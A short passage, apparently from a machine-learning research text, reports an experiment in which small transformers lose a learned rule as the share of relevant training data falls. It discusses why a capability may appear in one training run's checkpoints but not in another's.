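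A model can lose a circuit it has already formed if it then gets too little relevant data. In an artificial task, Dong trained small transformers until they had learned a rule and then reduced the share of training data that used it. The rule survived in all eight runs at 2 per cent, in five at 0.5 per cent, in two at 0.1 per cent and in none at zero. If a task's examples are barely frequent enough to maintain the ability, whether a checkpoint shows it may depend on how recently relevant examples appeared in training. A birth window found in one run could therefore be missing from another that used the same data in a different order.
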